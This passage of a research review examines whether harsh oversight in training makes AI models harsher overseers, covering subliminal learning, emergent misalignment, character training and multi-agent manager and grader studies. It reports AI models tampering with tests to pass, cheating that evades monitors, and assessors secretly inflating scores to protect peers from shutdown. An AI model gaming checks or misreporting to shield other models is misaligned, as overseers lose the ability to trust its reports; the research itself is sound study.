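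A severe grader could pass its standards on to a model it trains if it changed which answers count as good, for example by failing any essay with a minor omission. The model should learn to avoid minor omissions, and it might then treat them as unacceptable in other models' work.

That last step is untested, since neither study had its trained models grade anything. A model can learn to write answers that a judge rates highly without learning to judge by the same criteria, just as an employee can follow a manager's fussy formatting rules without imposing them on anyone else. Graders' tendency to favour models similar to themselves does make the step more likely. A test would be easy to add, since the two Llama copies could grade the same set of answers.

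### Traits hidden in numbers and scores

A model might also acquire an overseer's trait from training data unrelated to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, a "teacher" model that has a favourite animal writes lists of numbers. The researchers remove anything that isn't a number, fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student often names the same animal as the teacher.

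The numbers transmit the preference because a teacher model that prefers cats produces slightly different numbers from one that doesn't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In the small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. In OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained, so frequencies don't fully explain it.

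The effect is much stronger when teacher and student are the same model. Some of the parameters that shape the numbers a cat-loving model generates also make it name cats, and a copy of the model has the same overlap. Tang and colleagues tested how similar the two models need to be by comparing students with controls taught by a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
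|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the figures for unrelated models were well above chance, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. But the effects between such models are small, and other researchers have found little or nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, and found no transfer. For instance, a Qwen student trained on a cat-loving OLMo's numbers named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student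 trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in only a few percent.

Skills can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in words and then had it answer general instructions. In the stronger version of the experiment, a student built on the same model and trained on those answers reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, compared with about 27% for the student of an ordinary Qwen teacher. A student from the Nemotron family gained nothing. An overseer's skill at finding errors might also spread this way, and researchers would then have to distinguish it from inherited severity.

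Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above its original 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer in a Pythia model after fine-tuning all its parameters, so LoRA can't be the only cause.

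An orchestrator usually works under different instructions from those it had in training. Because of this sensitivity to prompts, an overseer might show a trait in a test that repeats the training prompt but not in real use, or the other way round.

### Can a judge's scores alone carry harshness?

In all of these experiments the student learned from text that the teacher wrote, but a grader often supplies only verdicts. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that verdicts alone can also pass on a preference. A neutral student wrote number lists, and a judge instructed to love a particular animal labelled which lists it preferred. The researchers calculated those preferences by comparing how probable each list was for the judge with and without the instruction. Training the student on the labels tended to raise its preference for that animal,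 and training on reversed labels lowered it.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer to the question of harsh oversight than any other published experiment found so far. It trained small Llama and Qwen models, the students, with GRPO, which compares a model's answers within a group. The students received only scores from the judge. Each judge was a copy of the student's own base model with an added instruction, which said either that it loved being harsh or that it loved being gentle. The student wrote lists of made-up words or of numbers, and its score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the list. Neither "harsh" nor "gentle" could appear in the lists.

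Their analysis extends the earlier point that only differences between scores matter. Let *B* measure how strongly the student favours completing "I am" with "harsh" rather than "gentle". For a small step of training,

change in *B* ≈ η × sum of *A*(*c*) *k*(*c*),

where the sum runs over the lists *c* that the student wrote. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, *A*(*c*) is the advantage of a list, and *k*(*c*) is the amount by which making that list more probable also raises *B*. The lists mean nothing, but *k* is rarely exactly zero because the same parameters produce both the lists and the model's descriptions of itself.

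Suppose the student writes four lists.

| List | Advantage from the judge that loves harshness | Advantage from the judge that loves gentleness | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The sum is 0.4 under the judge that favors harshness and 0 under the other, so the two copies of the student begin to describe themselves differently. If *k* were 0.1 for both B and C, each sum would be 0.2 and the judges' disagreement would have no effect. A judge's trait passes to the student only if the judges disagree about lists that affect how that student describes itself.

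This explains why the base model matters here too. In their main tests, which used favourite animals instead of harshness, the researchers established an effect in 18 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. When they replaced the judge with one from another model family, none of the 46 met their standard for an effect. The new judges' scores also depended on their favourite animal, but the paired judges disagreed about different lists than the original pairs had. In two combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the paired judges differed, and the effect disappeared.

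Kim and Choi tested harshness with 40 pairs of training runs in each of four combinations. In each pair, one student's judge favored harshness and the other's favored gentleness.

| Student and lists | Effect on self-description after 80 steps (*d*) | Statistically established? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, made-up words | 0.95 | Yes |
| Qwen, numbers | 0.62 | Yes |
| Llama, made-up words | 0.07 | No |
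| Llama, numbers | 0.10 | No |

A *d* of 0.95 is about twice the pooled estimate for maltreatment in families, but *d* can be large for models just because copies of one model vary little. The Qwen student's estimated probability of choosing the harsher of two self-descriptions rose by less than one percentage point. In one Llama combination, the probability shifted 0.75 points toward the gentler description.

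Training can also move a student away from the judge's trait. With Qwen and number lists, a student trained under a judge that preferred rudeness described itself as more polite than its twin by the end of training (*d* = −0.57), although its results on a forced-choice test moved toward rudeness at some earlier points. If an overseer's trait produced its opposite like this, the result would match the reversal hypothesis, but the cause would be an accident of the parameters rather than a lesson the model drew from its treatment.

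The experiment has other limits as evidence about transmission. The judge favored harshness but didn't treat the student harshly, since its scores were no more punishing in any way that affected GRPO. Its score was the probability it assigned to the text, whereas most graders in practice read an answer and write a mark. The students also only answered questions about their manner, and describing itself as harsh may have no effect on how a model reviews a subagent's code.

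### From one bad habit to a general change

Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of harmful output, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly much more widely. If harsh supervision spread in the same way, which would fit the general-harshness hypothesis, a model trained to write hostile code reviews might threaten subagents in every field, punish them more heavily and perhaps deceive users as well.

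In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six narrow kinds of harmful material, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful output but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A researcher who only asked models whether they were fair supervisors could miss the second kind.

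In these experiments the model learned to produce harmful output itself. A model that reads threats and replies helpfully gets no such practice, so emergent misalignment gives little reason to expect it to become threatening. But harsh oversight could teach bad conduct indirectly by leaving honest work unrewarded.

Suppose a grader's standard is so high that three honest attempts at a programming task score 0, while a fourth that tampers with the tests scores 1. Under GRPO, the honest attempts each get an advantage of −0.58 and the cheating attempt gets +1.73, so training strongly reinforces the cheating. Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

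The evidence that reward hacking leads to wider misconduct is mixed. In work at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found low rates of misalignment, which they reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. One set of tests examined whether different training prompts could limit the problem, but Golechha and colleagues agreed in a later discussion that the low rates and fairly wide error bars made it hard to say much about those tests.

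A model may also misbehave after such training because it is seeking reward, rather than because its general character has changed. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes reward-seeking, in which a model forms an idea of what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. The post compares this to an image classifier that learns which hospital took an X-ray instead of learning the signs of disease, and so looks accurate until someone tests it on images from another hospital. A reward-seeking model might also try to satisfy or evade whatever system was monitoring it.

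The two explanations predict different behaviour from an overseer. A model with a generally harsher character would threaten subagents whether or not anyone was scoring its management. A reward-seeking model would threaten them when it believed a grader favoured toughness, and stop when cues suggested the grader favoured patience. Testing an overseer under only one set of cues couldn't distinguish the explanations.

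### Does good character protect a model?

Many developers train a model to follow a written description of how it should behave. A model first trained this way to supervise patiently might resist the effects of harsh oversight later. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested how well such character training holds up when later training rewards the opposite behaviour.

The researchers taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The original model rarely showed the last two preferences, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. The model learned the rules first from invented documents that described them, then from example answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded it for following them.

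The researchers next used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking two of the rules. In one experiment, the model earned a high score for answering harmful requests, but only those rewritten as math problems.

| Model | Harmful answers after 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | About the same |
| Character-trained models | 60% | About the same as the original model |
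| Character-trained models, with the rules still rewarded on some other prompts | Lower than without this reward | 65% |

Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. A model that had learned all the rules except the one against harm resisted the change about as well, so the delay wasn't due to that rule.

The character-trained models did differ in how they reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Similarly, if training rewarded threats, an orchestrator that had learned to be patient might keep the rule against threatening subagents but decide that a warning about ending their run was only a reminder of the deadline.

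In the other experiment, the models worked on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. On a different kind of task, single written requests that stated how the answer would be graded, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. Neither kind of training produced much extreme misalignment in general conversation, though both made the models somewhat more likely to take harmful actions in a test of agents.

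So character training protected the models best in situations unlike the ones in which they were rewarded for misbehaving. This is fairly encouraging for oversight. If harsh training covers only a model's own programming work, a patient character might survive when the model becomes an orchestrator. That character would probably not survive training that directly rewards harsh management.

Khursheed and colleagues also found an example of detection bias. On one set of programming tasks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. Counting only the cheating the monitors caught would make character training look more effective than it was.

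The study used one fairly small model and ran character training only once for each version of the rules. The researchers also describe the training against the rules as deliberately artificial. Developers are unlikely to reward harmful answers on purpose, so ordinary training might weaken a model's character more slowly, or hardly at all.

### How to tell the routes apart

The routes can all make an overseer harsher, but they need different kinds of training and should change different parts of its style.

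| Route | Training that should be enough | Main change when the model supervises | Change to the training that should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying text | Examples of harsh critiques | More threats and harsher wording | Rewriting the critiques in a gentle tone |
| Adopting standards | Scores or labels from a strict judge | Different work accepted and rejected, without any change in tone | Using a judge with different criteria |
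| Hidden traits | Scores or unrelated text from a judge with the trait | Whatever trait the judge had | Using a judge built on an unrelated model |
| General change | Practice at harmful conduct in one area | Several kinds of harshness, plus misconduct in the model's own work | Removing the harmful practice |

In the billing example, an orchestrator that had copied harsh critiques might threaten the subagent that switched off the failing tests but accept the same repairs as a gentler orchestrator would. An orchestrator with stricter standards might politely send back a sound repair because the comments were untidy. An orchestrator whose general character had changed might threaten the subagent and also tell the company that all the tests had passed.

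Adopted standards and hidden traits are the hardest to separate, since both can come from scores alone. A researcher could train two copies of a model, each under a different judge, with both judges following the same strict criteria. One judge would be built on the same base model as the copies and the other on an unrelated model. If both copies became similarly harsh, that would point to adopted standards, while harshness only in the copy trained under the related judge would point to a hidden trait. The researcher would first have to confirm that the two judges accept and reject the same answers, because Liu and colleagues found that judges with identical rubrics can train models quite differently.

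To tell a general change from reward-seeking, researchers would need to have the overseer supervise the same subagents under different cues about who is grading it and what that grader rewards. If some copies have had character training, the timing of the test also matters. In the harmful-request experiment, character training would have seemed to give substantial protection if the only test had come after 60 steps, but almost none if it had come after 120.

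## How do models behave when put in charge of other models?

Nobody has yet run those tests on overseers, but researchers have put models in charge of other models as managers, guards, orchestrators and graders. They changed the overseer's role, pay, instructions or subordinates, and mostly used the models as developers had released them. No study compared copies of one model trained under harsher and milder oversight. The results still show how much an overseer's conduct can change while its training stays the same.

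### A game with a manager

The fullest of these studies is the Hierarchical Game, which Seyedin and colleagues published in August 2026. It builds on the public goods game, which economists use to study whether people will pay toward something that everyone shares. Five agents play for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent that contributes *c* tokens earns

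(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / 5.

An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so an agent interested only in its own earnings should contribute nothing. But if all five agents contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

In most of the experiments, one agent is the manager and has the punishment budget described earlier. It also has ten tokens per round for rewards, and each token it spends gives the recipient three. Whatever the manager spends comes out of its own earnings. Workers, unlike the manager, see only the total contributions.

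With these payoffs, even a selfish manager has a reason to punish. A worker that keeps all its tokens instead of contributing them gains 13.6 tokens. The manager can spend five tokens to take 15 from the worker, which more than cancels that gain. If the worker then contributes everything in the next round, the manager's share of the pool rises by 6.4 tokens, more than the five it spent.

Seyedin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, none of which is among the strongest models of December 2026. The twelve experiments added or changed one feature at a time. The percentages below are the share of turns in which an agent contributed anything.

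| What the experiment changed | Main result |
|---|---|
| No manager and no messages | From 0% (Qwen) to 100% (Claude) |
| Messages allowed, still no manager | Average rose from 59% to 92% with public messages |
| A fixed, elected or rotating manager | Grok rose from 16% to 100%, Qwen from 0% to between 56% and 76% |
| Five different models, elected manager | 99% to 100% in every mix |
| The same mixes without a manager | Fell by 9 to 19.5 points in mixes with Qwen, and by 0.5 in the one without |
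| Three agents of one model, two of another | The majority's behaviour usually prevailed |
| A salary or a charge for managing | The salary led three more models to offer private deals |
| Hidden or anonymous punishment | Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke more promises |
| A manager of one model, workers of another | The workers' model decided how often they contributed |
| Agents told the others were human, AI, mixed or unknown | Little change |
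| A repeat of that test with Qwen and Grok | Little change |
| Agents told which models the others were | No change |

Counting any contribution as cooperation makes some models look more generous than they were. In the first experiment, Claude had a 100% cooperation rate but contributed an average of half its tokens.

### Good players and good managers

Seyedin and colleagues ranked the models as managers by how much their groups earned. The ranking looks quite different from how the models behaved as players.

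| Model | Turns with a contribution, no manager | Average gain per agent with a fixed manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 340 tokens |
| Grok | 16% | 330 tokens |
| Gemini | 96% | 323 tokens |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 310 tokens |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 279 tokens |
| Qwen | 0% | 227 tokens |

Grok was a free-rider but managed well. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as one of the most reliable contributors whose groups came only fifth. The other four models held the same rank in both columns, so how a model plays and how it manages may be related. But two of the six models were large exceptions, so how a particular model played is not a safe basis for predicting how it would manage.

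The ranking has a flaw because the manager and workers in each group were the same model. Grok's groups may have done well because Grok manages well or because Grok workers respond well to being managed. GPT-4o workers were also cautious. When agents could exchange messages but had no manager, GPT-4o contributed an average of 10 tokens and Grok 19.

One experiment put one model in charge of four copies of another. Groups with Qwen workers contributed an average of 19.0 tokens under Grok, 18.4 under Claude and 13.4 under GPT-4o. This suggests that Grok manages better than GPT-4o, although each pairing had only two trials. A manager could also get poor results from good workers. Claude workers always contributed something, but their groups averaged 19.9 tokens under Grok and 10.0 under Qwen.

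Claude's and Grok's groups earned similar amounts under very different styles of management, so group earnings don't show how harsh a manager was. Claude sent 43 private messages per 100 turns, many of them offering deals, while Grok sent one and relied on punishment. All 13 of Claude's private warnings about punishment came while it was campaigning to become manager, which suggests that the election prompted them.

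The experiment with mixed managers and workers also can't show which models were more punitive. Its results table lists no punishments or rewards for any pairing, but the reported earnings are inconsistent with that. Under the stated rules, five agents contributing everything for 20 rounds would create 1,200 extra tokens, but the table gives 1,520 for Claude managing Grok. Either the table omits some rewards or the researchers calculated earnings differently.

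Chance also had a large effect. Two of the experiments included the same condition, with no manager and no messages. Gemini contributed in 96% of turns in the first and 55.5% in the second, while DeepSeek contributed in 64% and 97%. Seyedin and colleagues ran at most five trials of each setup and give no estimates of variance, so the ten-token gap between Claude and Grok as managers is weak evidence of a real difference.

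### What the game means for transmission

The simplest transmission claim is that training leaves a model with a certain level of harshness or selfishness, which it shows in every role. Grok's results fit this claim badly. Grok took from the common pool in most of its turns, so by this claim it should have been a poor or exploitative manager.

A better explanation is that every agent was instructed to maximise its own earnings. Without a manager, an agent earns most by contributing nothing. Under a manager who punishes free-riders, it earns most by contributing, and the manager earns most by getting the others to contribute. Grok may have pursued the same goal in all three positions. GPT-4o contributed even when its instructions gave it no reason to, and as a manager it rarely used its budgets.

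This isn't evidence against transmission in general. The models came to the game with their developers' training, and nobody outside those companies knows whose was harsher. Keeping one's tokens is also not a style of supervision, so like-for-like transmission implies nothing about it. But the game does give researchers a reason not to infer how a harshly trained model will treat its subordinates from how it behaves as a subordinate.

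Paying a salary for managing also changed how the models behaved. Without one, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. With a salary of five tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok started offering them, at rates of 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 per 100 turns, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26. GPT-4o made no deals with or without the salary. Testing only without a salary would have missed this behavior in three of the six models.

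Results from games like this are also sensitive to wording. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) examines the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. It warns that many studies of models in this game overlook how much slight changes to the system prompt can affect the results. A manager may therefore look generous under one prompt but not under a paraphrase of it.

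### Does authority make models harsh?

*I Want to Break Free!* (2024), an early study by Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, tested whether models are cruel when they have power over others. Its simulated prison was inspired by the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, a much-criticised study in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. One agent played a guard with orders to maintain control, and another played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers told some guards to be abusive and others to be respectful, and gave the rest no personality.

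They ran 2,000 conversations with five open models but dropped two that mostly failed at the task, for example by swapping roles. A classifier then measured how many messages were toxic. Compared with guards that had no assigned personality, abusive guards raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points and respectful guards lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10.

Toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had an assigned personality. Campedelli and colleagues conclude that assigning the roles was enough to produce antisocial behaviour. But the experiment didn't include conversations between the same models as equals, so it doesn't show how much toxicity the roles added. "Guard" is also a loaded word, because a model was probably trained on many stories about brutal guards. The same model might behave quite differently as a "team lead" with the same powers.

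The guards' toxicity seems to have come from the opening instructions rather than from provocation. It usually stayed level or peaked early, and one agent's toxicity seldom predicted how toxic the other's next message would be. The researchers used standard versions of the models and didn't vary their training, so the results can't link a guard's toxicity to how that model had been overseen.

Later studies used more ordinary kinds of authority. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) assigned models to 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef. Rank affected how some models spoke. GPT-4.1 used words like "we" more often in the senior role than in the junior one (3.7% of its words against 2.9%) and words like "I" less often (1.7% against 2.3%), as human leaders do. Two of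 the smaller models showed no such difference.

Rank had a modest effect on influence. GPT-5 persuaded its partner in 18.2% of conversations as the senior partner and 15.7% as the junior one. It complied with 7.4% of harmful requests from a superior and 5.2% from a subordinate. Models might therefore be slightly more likely to follow bad instructions from an orchestrator than the same instructions from an equal. These results don't show that seniority made the models harsher, and the main comparisons changed only the assigned rank.

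### Hidden orchestrators

Many orchestrators work out of sight of the agents they coordinate. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether this matters, using 365 runs with groups of five agents. Every agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they all had the same training. Some groups had a visible leader, some a hidden orchestrator and some nobody in charge. Fukui registered the hypotheses before analysing the data, but after collecting part of it.

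In one task, the agents discussed increasingly abusive demands from an automated building manager. Fukui scored each group on a "dissociation index", which rose with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and fell with the number of sexual words. Under heavy ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than groups with a visible leader (confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). The index's name comes from psychiatry, but it only counts words and message types, so a high score isn't evidence of anything like a dissociative state.

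The largest difference was in the use of private monologue, though Fukui hadn't preregistered this analysis. Hidden orchestrators used it for 44% of their actions, compared with 22% for visible leaders and 11% for the hidden orchestrators' workers. Hidden orchestrators also wrote less in public than their workers, whereas visible leaders wrote more than theirs.

The prompts may explain much of this, since the hidden orchestrator was told that the other members didn't know it existed and couldn't directly see its statements. A model that takes this literally has little reason to address the group, and the obvious alternative is private monologue. The orchestrator may therefore have just been following its instructions, though Fukui interprets the result as a retreat by the power-holder.

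Visibility had no measurable effect on the quality of the work. In a separate task, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted faults. Every group found at least one, and the groups found each fault in at least 98% of runs. The task was too easy to show whether visibility made a difference.

### The power to send work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated the effect of an important power for an orchestrator, the authority to send work back. Teams of models wrote market reports about 43 laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and produced each report twice. In one version the manager could only comment, while in the other it could reject work and require a revision, up to twice per report. The same models filled the same roles both times, so differences in training between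 models couldn't explain the result.

The managers used their power in 32 of the 43 reports, even though there were few factual errors to fix. A later check found that 85 of the 86 finished reports gave every product specification correctly. The managers' prompt may have encouraged this, since it gave them "absolute authority" to force revisions and listed questions to ask after each step.

A panel of model graders rated the reports slightly lower for usefulness when the manager could force revisions (4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.72). The first drafts were about equally good either way. When told to revise, writers typically kept most of the text and added qualifications, so the final reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could". The evidence about quality is weak, because two human raters who compared some of the reports disagreed about which were better.

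These managers were demanding but not punitive, since workers faced no penalty for ignoring them. A prompt that gives an overseer a checklist and the power to reject work can lead to frequent rejections, which might be mistaken for severity inherited from the overseer's own training and oversight.

### Graders that favour similar models

Overseers can also be too lenient. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders favour answers from their own model family. Graders from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. No grader judged its own answers.

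Favouritism is hard to measure because some families write better answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so a fair Qwen grader would often choose them. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the credit that different graders gave to the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62% of the available credit from the Qwen grader and 54% from the other three graders. All four graders favoured their own family's answers, by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

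Graders may prefer answers from their own family mainly because they treat familiar text as good text, rather than out of loyalty. They found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the grader's choice in 55% of pairs, so a preference for one's own family is only one of several reasons a verdict may be unfair.

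In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap and found a similar preference, with graders giving higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own. The researchers also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. If a subagent and its orchestrator share a blind spot, the orchestrator may approve faulty work.

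A grader that passes flawed work may have missed the flaw through poor judgement rather than forgiven it, and poor judgement can also make it too severe on other tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that graders gave too much credit to code with clear names and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. In another case, an agent reviewing a contract correctly identified a three-year lock-in as the main problem, but the grader failed it for overlooking a punctuation error.

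Neither study of graders' preference for similar models tested whether that preference depends on how the graders had been overseen. Related models also share much besides their developer's oversight methods.

### Graders that know the consequences

A grader's verdict can also depend on what it is told will happen to the model being graded. In *Context Over Content* (2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. They kept the responses and graders the same but added a sentence to some prompts saying that low scores would lead to the graded model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

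The clearest changes were in the grading of subtly harmful responses. On one set of these, a Qwen grader labelled 38.7% unsafe with no stated consequence and 32.7% when low scores meant retraining. A DeepSeek grader labelled 33.1% unsafe with no stated consequence, 26.0% when the consequence was retraining, 30.8% when it was shutdown and 23.3% when it was release to the public.

The DeepSeek grader was most lenient when a high score would put a possibly unsafe model in front of millions of people. If it had been trying to spare the other model, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the graders have learned to avoid conflict. But they didn't test an extra sentence that mentioned no consequences, so some of the change may come from adding any sentence at all. The DeepSeek grader's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so reading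 it would not have revealed the bias.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports stronger behaviour in eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In some tests, a model had to assess another model that would be shut down if it scored badly. Assessors sometimes inflated the other model's scores, though nobody had asked them to protect it. They protected models more when records described a history of good cooperation, but they also protected uncooperative models to some degree.

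The assessors didn't all behave alike. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, while Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused assessments that would lead to a shutdown. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know the cause. The possibilities include role-playing, patterns in the training text and an idea of harm that safety training had made too broad.

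The size of the effect is uncertain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the models, which found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. But some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they reran one model. The replication then replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would be fired. Across four models, the assessors protected the human about as much as the AI.

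### Does leniency count against transmission?

The transmission hypothesis is that harsh oversight in training makes a model a harsher overseer than it would otherwise have been, not that overseers are usually harsh. Leniency is therefore not strong evidence against it, because a harshly trained model can be lenient and still be harsher than a mildly trained copy.

Suppose a mildly trained overseer rejects 50 of 100 faulty pieces of work when rejection has no serious consequences. Suppose also that harsh training raises that number by 10, and knowing that rejection will shut down the subagent lowers it by 20.

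| Overseer | Rejections with no serious consequences | Rejections when the subagent would be shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly trained | 50 | 30 |
| Harshly trained | 60 | 40 |

If someone tested only the harshly trained overseer, and only under the threat of shutdown, it would let 60 faulty pieces through and seem lenient, even though training had made it stricter. Seeing the effect of training requires comparing both copies under the same consequences.

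The leniency findings weaken a strong version of the claim, that harsh oversight makes models severe regardless of other factors. Developers test and grade their commercial models extensively, yet many of those models were lenient toward other models. This is only weak evidence, because the studies didn't measure how harsh any model's training had been.

These lenient verdicts don't support the reversal hypothesis, even though it predicts them, because they fit equally well with no transmission at all. Familiar text, shared blind spots and a general reluctance to cause harm could each produce them. In the replication, the assessors protected human employees to a similar extent, which counts against the idea that models spare other models because they have been through similar training.

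More likely, several influences act on an overseer at once, sometimes in opposite directions. An orchestrator could reject too much work because its prompt encourages revision, and still approve a related model's errors because it would have made the same mistakes itself.

### How much is left for training history?

Role, incentives and instructions can explain most of the striking behavior in these studies, regardless of how the models themselves were overseen. The studies measured different things on different scales, so we can't put a percentage on each factor. But researchers repeatedly produced large changes in behavior with a few lines of text, without altering the model's parameters.

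Instructions can remove most of the effect of rank. Vijjini and colleagues told models about the influence of rank and asked them not to show it. GPT-5's compliance with harmful requests fell to 0.3% for requests from a superior and 0.2% for those from a subordinate. Llama 3.1 8B changed much less, from 9.0% to 6.8% for requests from a superior. An instruction to supervise patiently might likewise work well on one orchestrator and barely affect another.

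*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that graders built on different models disagreed on an average of 36.5% of ambiguous items, even with the same role and prompt. Past oversight is only one possible reason for this disagreement, but its effect could also be larger than the disagreement suggests. If harsh training made one model stricter while its weaker skills made it miss more faults, it could reject as much work as a mildly trained model, which would hide the effect of training.

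Two studies examined the effect of training more directly by testing models at different stages of it. Vijjini and colleagues compared versions of two models that had learned from example answers with versions that had also learned from preferences between answers. After the preference training, senior speakers' advantage in persuasion rose from 3.4 to 3.8 percentage points in Mistral and from 2.7 to 2.9 in OLMo, but neither change was statistically significant. The replication of the peer-preservation study tested a smaller OLMo model at three stages and added up the rates of four kinds of misconduct, including inflated scores. The totals were 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1.

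These results suggest that ordinary preference training doesn't greatly change how models respond to rank or how readily they protect others. They provide little evidence about harsh oversight, because nothing indicates that the additional training the later versions received was harsher.

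## Do models pass on harsh treatment received during a task?

A model can also be treated harshly after training. An orchestrator may work under another orchestrator that rejects its reports without explanation or threatens to replace it. If this leads it to treat its own subagents worse, harshness has passed down the hierarchy without any change to the model's parameters. Studying this effect costs much less than studying the effects of training, because researchers can use existing models as they are. But someone who reads only an overseer's transcripts could easily mistake it for a result of training.

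Treatment can leave a trace in three places.

| Place | What holds the trace | How long it lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (also called weights) | Numbers that training changed | For every later use of the model | Return to a copy saved before the training |
| Context | The text of the current conversation | Until the conversation ends | Start a new conversation |
| Memory | Saved files that go back into the context later | Until someone edits or deletes them | Delete or restore the files |

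Memory is the easiest to confuse with training, since both outlast a conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory works in OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, messages and saved files. Each agent has files for its personality, operating instructions, long-term notes and daily logs, and it can rewrite all of them. The program puts the personality and instruction files into the context at every turn.

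Suppose such an agent spends a week under an abusive manager and adds "assume every report is false until proved" to its operating instructions. A month later, it would look like a naturally distrustful model. Deleting its long-term notes wouldn't remove the instruction, which is in a different file.

### Bad supervisors and hostile memories

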